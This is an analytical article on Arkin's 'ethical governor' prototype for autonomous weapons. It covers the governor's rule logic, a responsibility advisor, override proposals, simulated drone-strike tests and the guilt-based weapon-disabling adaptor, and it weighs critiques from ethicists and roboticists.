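The 2009 prototype of the governor applied its rules using propositional logic, which joins whole statements with "and", "or" and "not". The published design was more ambitious, and its diagram labels the rule-applying part "Deontic Logic". Deontic logic has special operators for "it is obligatory that" and "it is forbidden that", so a program can reason about duties themselves, including what to do when two of them conflict. In the prototype, "prohibition" and "obligation" are just labels on records. The labels have an effect because the algorithm tests the prohibitions first and lets any one of them block an attack.

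Arkin and colleagues argue that simple logic is enough here because the laws of war and the rules of engagement are fairly clear about what is required and forbidden. They think deontic logic would be more useful for robots in healthcare or close personal relationships. Their article specifies first-order predicate logic. Unlike propositional logic, it can express general rules such as "for every building x, if x is a hospital, then …", but the article's cultural-property rule does not use this capability.

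The argument is reasonable for rules as simple as "do not fire outside the mission boundary", but less convincing for the laws of war as a whole. Arkin did not treat the matter as settled. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, he lists several "daunting problems remaining", including how to use modal logics, such as deontic logic, to turn international protocols and battlefield ethics into a form that machines can use.

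The prototype also treats evidence differently from the original design. The designers expected the governor to update its confidence in a target's identity as new information arrived from the Global Information Grid, the US military's network for sharing intelligence. They had not chosen a method but thought it would likely be probabilistic. The prototype's interpreter works with true-or-false statements. Once "TargetDiscriminated" is true, the interpreter treats a target that barely passed the threshold the same as one the robot identified with near certainty.

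The project also recommended building ethical limits into the behaviors so that the controller would propose fewer unlawful attacks, but Arkin does not list this among the components that the laboratory implemented. The prototype governor therefore had to catch every unlawful proposal on its own.

The prototype's modular construction makes it easier to improve, and its designers intended the Lisp interpreter to be replaceable. The laboratory later reused the general architecture for a governor that monitors conversations between people with Parkinson's disease and their caregivers. Dennis and Fisher describe this governor, by Shim and Arkin, as replacing the constraints with a rule-based system. When it detects cues such as raised voices, it selects a spoken comment or a gesture to ease the situation.

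### The responsibility advisor

The governor relies on a person having already accepted responsibility for the mission. The responsibility advisor obtains that acceptance. Arkin and colleagues designed the advisor partly in answer to the philosopher Robert Sparrow, who argued that fully autonomous weapons are unethical because somebody must be responsible for any war crime, and it would be unjust to blame the commander for the machine's actions. They replied that people can solve this problem by explicitly accepting responsibility at every step.

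They partly implemented the advisor in MissionLab's mission-planning interface. It takes the operator through five steps:

1. **Authorization.** The operator enters a name, a military ID number and the date of their latest training. A server standing in for the Global Information Grid checks them.
2. **Mission selection.** The operator chooses from missions that a commander has already approved, and can review each one's history or rehearse it in simulation.
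3. **Obligations.** The advisor displays the mission's obligations one at a time in plain language, and the operator must accept each one. It follows each with related cases from the news and the laws that apply to them.
4. **Prohibitions.** The operator reviews and accepts any prohibitions that are new or have changed since their training.
5. **Final acceptance.** The operator types their name to accept responsibility for the mission.

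The advisor then passes the obligations and prohibitions to the governor, so the governor enforces the same rules the operator accepted. However, the operator does not review every rule, and is expected to remember unchanged prohibitions from training. The typed name is good evidence that somebody accepted responsibility, but weaker evidence that they understood what the robot might do. It also does not resolve Sparrow's worry that blaming them could be unfair.

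Arkin and colleagues also proposed a way to overrule the governor during a mission. Two people, ideally the operator and their immediate superior, would have to enter separate codes to enable an attack that the governor had forbidden. The operator would first see an explanation of each violated constraint and have to acknowledge it. The system would then report the override to higher authorities, including military lawyers. From that point the robot would count as an extension of the soldier rather than an autonomous machine, and the people who overrode the governor would be responsible for what the robot did. A single operator could stop an attack that the governor had approved immediately, without reading any explanation.

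The proposal defines the override as an "exclusive or", which reverses whatever the governor has decided. This makes it a risky way to stop an attack. If the operator overrides an attack the governor has approved, and the governor then withdraws its approval while the override is still in force, the reversal would enable the weapons. Elsewhere in the same paper, the operator sets the permission directly to "false", which avoids this problem.

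The override remained a concept. Its designers generally advised against letting people use it to enable forbidden attacks, and suggested that it might be wise to leave out that option, so that an operator could use the override only to stop the robot from firing.

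## The simulated engagements and what they show

The researchers tested the ethical governor by sending a simulated drone into situations where an attack would be unlawful or would endanger civilians. They described two of these runs in detail, and Arkin covered others in a 2009 book.

The drone is a fixed-wing aircraft that flies a set path over two kill zones. The first zone contains a cemetery, and the second contains a hospital and an apartment building. Inside the zones, the drone may attack groups of enemy soldiers, small convoys and tanks. It carries four Hellfire missiles and two GBU-12s, which are 500-pound guided bombs. The area has no known high-priority targets, so the researchers set military necessity at 2, which permits only low collateral damage.

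They also set the behavioral controller to propose an attack on every enemy the drone identified. A deployed robot would probably have a more restrained controller, but this choice made the test clearer, because any restraint had to come from the governor.

### The cemetery

In the first run, the drone finds a group of enemy soldiers attending a funeral in the cemetery, and the controller proposes to fire. The evidence generator produces statements that the target is identified, is a group of soldiers, is inside the kill zone and is near a cultural landmark. The first and last statements meet the conditions of the cultural-property prohibition, so the interpreter suppresses the attack.

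Arkin and colleagues modeled the run loosely on a real event. In September 2006, the Associated Press reported that the US military had declined to bomb a group of Taliban at a funeral. In the simulation, the governor also did not permit a strike.

The governor stopped the attack because somebody had labeled the cemetery a cultural landmark. The rule's text lists buildings for religion, art, science and charity, along with historic monuments, but not cemeteries. Without the label, none of the three prohibitions the researchers published for these runs would have stopped the attack. Any civilian mourners would then have counted only as possible collateral damage.

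### The convoy

In the second run, the drone identifies an enemy convoy in the other kill zone. The hospital is just to the west, the crowded apartment building is to the north, and a taxi is parked to the south. No prohibition applies this time, and the rule "Enemy convoys must be engaged" obliges the drone to attack. The collateral damage estimator then has to find a weapon and a release position.

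It uses figures that the researchers invented. These are the ones for a convoy of two to four vehicles:

| Weapon | Chance of neutralizing the convoy | Radius for enemy casualties | Radius for civilian casualties | Radius for damage to buildings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain gun (not carried on this mission) | 2% | 0.5 feet | 1 foot | 0.5 feet |
| Hellfire missile | 20% | 10 feet | 20 feet | 10 feet |
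| GBU-12 bomb | 90% | 1,000 feet | 2,000 feet | 500 feet |

The search starts with the bomb because it is the most effective weapon. The bomb can cause enemy casualties within a radius of 1,000 feet, so the search can move the point of impact off the convoy and away from the buildings.

The researchers give no distances, so this example uses invented ones. Suppose the hospital, the apartment building and the taxi are each 400 feet from the convoy. A bomb that lands on the convoy would damage both buildings, since they are within 500 feet. If it lands 300 feet east and 300 feet south of the convoy instead, both buildings are about 760 feet away and escape damage. The convoy is about 420 feet from the impact, still well within range, but the taxi is only about 320 feet away.

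The simulated search ended in much the same way. It rejected a position from which the bomb would have damaged the hospital, then found one that spared both buildings but might kill the people in the taxi. The governor permitted the attack.

A prohibition protected the hospital from damage at any level of military necessity. The apartment building was safe only because damaging it would have exceeded the limit for this mission. At military necessity 5, the prototype's table would have allowed that damage.

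The bomb's civilian casualty radius is four times its building damage radius, so it covers 16 times the area. In the example above, both buildings are undamaged, but everyone in them is within the casualty radius. The researchers report that civilian casualties would be low. Given these figures, either the apartment building was more than 1,000 feet from the convoy or the estimate left out people in undamaged buildings.

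The taxi shows the flaw in searching weapon by weapon. The researchers found no release position for the bomb that eliminated the risk to civilians, but a Hellfire missile would have spared the taxi unless it struck within 20 feet of the taxi. The search never reached the missile because it had already found an acceptable position for the bomb. The missile was much less likely to succeed. If each shot had an independent 20% chance, all four missiles together would have had a 59% chance of stopping the convoy, compared with 90% for one bomb. Whether that difference justifies the deaths of a taxi driver and passengers is a moral question, but the order of the search determined the outcome without anyone considering it.

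### Tests of the advisor and the adaptor

Arkin and colleagues ran a feasibility test of the responsibility advisor. An experimenter played an inexperienced user who logged on and tried to start a mission, so that they could check whether the advisor presented all the mission's obligations and prohibitions.

One mission re-enacted the Taliban funeral. The advisor showed the user that the mission required attacks on enemy forces but prohibited them near cultural property. The other was based on "Apache Rules the Night", a video in which a US helicopter crew fires on three insurgents planting a roadside bomb, killing two and wounding one. The pilot is then told to kill the wounded man. For a similar mission flown by a drone, the advisor displayed the user's obligations toward prisoners and under the laws of war.

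The test shows that the right text appeared on the screen, but it cannot show how an operator would react because the experimenter knew the software's purpose. The order to kill the wounded man also came in the middle of the attack, long after any briefing. Arkin and colleagues said they were running experiments on whether users who received advice followed the laws of war more closely than those who did not. Arkin's final report to the Army, later the same year, describes the advisor as demonstrated but does not include this comparison.

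In the test of the ethical adaptor, which Arkin and Ulam built, a simulated robot helicopter patrols two kill zones armed with guided bombs, Hellfire missiles and a chain gun. It bombs an enemy unit after estimating that the strike will kill no civilians and won't damage buildings excessively. Ground forces then report two dead civilians, and the robot detects that a nearby building is badly damaged.

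The adaptor multiplies each kind of harm by a weight and adds the results. It then scales the sum by a factor that falls as the mission becomes more important: 1 for low military necessity, 0.75 for medium and 0.5 for high. A civilian casualty has a weight of 1. Civilian casualties beyond what the target's military necessity allows have a weight of 50 for each level of underestimation, and excessive damage to buildings has a weight of 25. Any friendly casualty has infinite weight. With no friendly casualties, the bombing adds:

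0.75 × (2 × 1 + 1 × 50 + 1 × 25) = 57.75

The full formula also includes a threshold for each robot and a term for criticism from operators, but neither affects this example. A guilt level of 57.75 is above the limit for bombs, so the adaptor disables them. The helicopter attacks its next target with missiles and again kills more civilians than estimated. Its guilt level reaches the maximum of 100, and the adaptor disables every weapon until an operator overrides it or people review the mission afterward.

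Arkin and colleagues call the numbers arbitrary placeholders, but the formula adds points mainly for harm that exceeds the limits. The two deaths themselves account for only 1.5 of the 57.75 points. An attack that killed 20 civilians would add at most 15 points if the governor had predicted and permitted those deaths. The adaptor is therefore mainly a check on bad estimates. This is useful because a robot whose estimates keep failing should stop firing, but it offers little protection against a limit that was set too high.

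*Could Artificial Morals and Emotions Make Robots Safer?*, an article from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), objects that programmed guilt takes effect only after the weapon has committed an atrocity. Arkin accepts that guilt works this way, but he and his colleagues reply that a robot able to "throw down one's arms" after unexpected harm is better than one without such a mechanism. The reply is sound within limits, because the adaptor can only take weapons away. The adaptor helps the people near the second target, though in the test even they were not safe.

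### The limits of the evidence

The cemetery and convoy runs are good evidence that the prototype applies its rules as its designers intended. Each run follows one path through the decision rule. A prohibition blocks the attack in the cemetery run, while an obligation and an acceptable position permit it in the convoy run. Neither run includes a surrendering enemy, a target that no obligation covers, or a search that finds no acceptable weapon.

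The evidence used by a rule checker of this kind consists of true-or-false statements, so a program could test the checker on every combination instead of a few examples. Dennis and Fisher describe such a test of ETHAN, another ethical reasoning system, which chooses among flight plans for unmanned aircraft. The test confirmed that ETHAN selects a plan that breaks an ethical principle only when every other plan is worse.

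Even a complete check of the rules would not test whether the governor's evidence is accurate. Dennis and Fisher point out that the case studies supplied the necessary information as part of the scenario. The simulated drone was given the identity of its targets, whereas the laboratory's earlier corridor robot had to find a red object with a camera. Arkin and colleagues acknowledge that the accurate target discrimination they assume was "currently beyond the state-of-the-art in most situations".

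Arkin and colleagues did not report how often the governor would permit an unlawful attack or block a lawful one. They did not compare it with soldiers or pilots facing the same situations, and they did not test it on a real aircraft. The runs therefore cannot show that a robot with a governor would kill fewer civilians than a human crew. The researchers called the experiments a test of feasibility, which is a fair description.

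### Can a robot identify a lawful target?

In *Weapons of Indiscriminate Lethality* (2009), the roboticist Noel Sharkey named two especially serious problems with robot weapons: they cannot tell combatants from noncombatants or ensure that an attack is proportionate. He later called for a ban on autonomous lethal targeting by free-ranging robots in *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare*. He blamed some of the enthusiasm for such weapons on misunderstandings about what robots and artificial intelligence can do.

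Arkin does not claim that robots could already identify targets well enough. In a 2017 collection from the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, UNODA (2017), he gives reasons why they may eventually do it better than soldiers:

- A robot need not protect itself, so it can hold its fire when it is unsure.
- It may have better sensors and can combine information from many sources faster.
- It does not act out of fear or anger.
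- Its designers can avoid "scenario fulfillment", the human tendency under stress to fit new information to what one already believes. Arkin cites the USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988.

Arkin uses the same expectation to argue against an outright ban, on the grounds that such weapons might ultimately reduce civilian casualties.

The first reason is the most persuasive because it doesn't depend on a future invention. Soldiers sometimes shoot because waiting could get them killed, and a robot can wait. But waiting helps only if the robot can measure its own uncertainty. Suppose a drone observes 1,000 groups of people, 20 of them enemy fighters, and classifies 95% of each kind correctly. It will identify 19 enemy groups and mistake 49 civilian groups for enemies, so 72% of its supposed targets will be civilians. A stricter threshold would reduce these errors if the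 robot's certainty estimates are accurate.

The governor would catch few of these mistakes. Its prohibitions mostly concern where the target is, and it would count the misidentified civilians as enemy fighters when estimating damage. Arkin and colleagues wrote that without an override for forbidden attacks, the system "can only err on the side of not firing", but that is true only if the system has identified the target correctly.

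The philosopher Robert Sparrow, whose earlier argument about responsibility had helped prompt the creation of the advisor, concedes in *Robots and respect* that it may be much easier to distinguish lawful targets if the weapons operate only in narrowly restricted areas. He writes that the ethical case for autonomous targeting in such places is stronger than critics have usually admitted. He still objects to Arkin's standard that robots are acceptable once they outperform people, because it assumes that outcomes are what matter morally, an assumption many ethicists reject.

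According to Arkin's final report, 66% of respondents to the laboratory's own survey wanted stricter ethical standards for robots than for soldiers, and 56% found it unacceptable for an autonomous robot to take a human life. The survey was online and the typical respondent was a young, educated Western man with a positive view of robots, so the percentages may not reflect wider opinion.

### Can a program weigh lives against military gain?

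Sharkey's other objection is about proportionality, which requires someone to judge whether the military advantage outweighs the civilian casualties. Arkin and colleagues reply that their search covers more weapons and firing positions than a typical soldier might consider. This helps in the convoy run, where a hurried pilot might not have noticed that shifting the impact point would spare the hospital.

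But the reply is about searching for less harmful options, so it doesn't address Sharkey's objection about judging how much harm is acceptable. In the prototype, people made that judgment when they filled in the necessity table and gave the mission a 2, and the governor then looked up the answer. That way, a commander could inspect and challenge the table before the mission. But someone has to set a target's value before knowing who will be near it, and a convoy carrying wounded soldiers could receive the same 2 as one carrying missiles.

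### What happens when the rules miss a case?

Musandu (2014), an independent researcher in Nairobi, argues that the real world contains more situations than programs can handle. He suspects the governor has too few constraints and would become a "functionality choke", blocking so many legitimate attacks that armed forces would find the weapon useless. He also criticizes it for not learning on its own.

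Arkin and colleagues had deliberately excluded such learning because, if a robot's rules changed during a mission, the operator could no longer predict its behavior or meaningfully accept responsibility for it. They would allow changes to the constraints only between missions, in a form that people can read. Musandu may be right about the military disadvantage of blocked attacks, but a missing prohibition is more dangerous. Requiring an obligation does not solve that problem, because an obligation such as "Enemy convoys must be engaged" still applies in circumstances that nobody foresaw.

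In his UN paper, Arkin acknowledges that ethical rules are usually abstract, that their conditions are open to interpretation, and that they often conflict. He answers that war is a comparatively favorable case because international law already provides an agreed framework.

In *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics*, Englert, Siebert and Ziegler (2014) try to prove that no set of rules could be enough. In their thought experiment, an engineer with a criminal past delivers software for controlling railway switches. A robot must release her if the software is safe and detain her if it could ever send a train into a group of workers. The robot can read all the code, and one of the two choices is clearly right.

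Their proof relies on the halting problem, the question of whether a given program will eventually stop. Suppose a program A could always predict this correctly. Somebody could then write a program B that takes a program's code as input and uses A to predict whether that program stops when given its own code. B runs forever if A predicts that the program stops, and stops if A predicts that it runs forever. When B is given its own code, A's prediction about B must be wrong, so A cannot exist. Englert and colleagues show that the same obstacle prevents any robot from always judging the engineer correctly.

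The proof is valid but has little bearing on the governor, because the prototype checks a finite list of statements and always reaches an answer. The theorem also rules out only being right in every case, which leaves room for caution. A robot that detained everyone whose code it could not verify would never release a dangerous engineer. Englert and colleagues call their example artificial and do not claim that a human guard would do better. Their argument does refute any promise of a machine that always acts ethically.

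### Later governors

The laboratory's next governor, for people with Parkinson's disease and their caregivers, prompts a robot to act instead of blocking its actions. Patients often lose control of their facial muscles, so a caregiver may misread their feelings, and the relationship can suffer. Shim and Arkin took the rules from occupational therapy manuals and gave them to a small humanoid robot. The project shows that the architecture can serve another purpose but provides no evidence about weapons.

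Arkin then moved away from relying on a single ethical code. *Competing Ethical Frameworks Mediated by Moral Emotions in HRI* (Arkin, Borenstein and Wagner, 2019) describes a project on how robots can reconcile the answers that different ethical theories give. The US National Science Foundation funded the project for three years.

Researchers still compare their work with the governor. *Moral Rebel Agents* (2026) describes it as a filter that vetoes actions, and proposes a planner that changes the robot's task during execution for moral reasons. *A Real-Time Neuro-Symbolic Ethical Governor for Safe Decision Control* (2026) applies the idea of an ethical governor to robot arms. Its governor combines a continuous risk estimate with a symbolic rule check, which could preserve some of the uncertainty that the 2009 prototype discarded.

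*Mechanical Conscience* (2026) names the governor and similar systems as its closest predecessors. It criticizes them for judging only single actions or short plans. Its own method tracks a robot's whole course of behavior with a running total called "mechanical guilt". The criticism is accurate for the governor by itself, but Arkin and Ulam's adaptor was already accumulating guilt over a mission in 2009.

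These are new designs, and nobody appears to have rerun the cemetery and convoy scenarios. Researchers would probably have to rebuild the governor first, because the laboratory appears never to have released its code. The manual for MissionLab 7.0 is older than the 2009 prototype, so it does not document the governor. The project page of the Georgia Tech Mobile Robot Laboratory lists only MissionLab under software, and Arkin's final report offers demonstration videos. Musandu complained in 2014 that only part of the source code was public. The published algorithms are detailed enough to guide a reconstruction, but the simulations used many more constraints than the researchers published, so anyone rebuilding the governor would have to write the missing ones.
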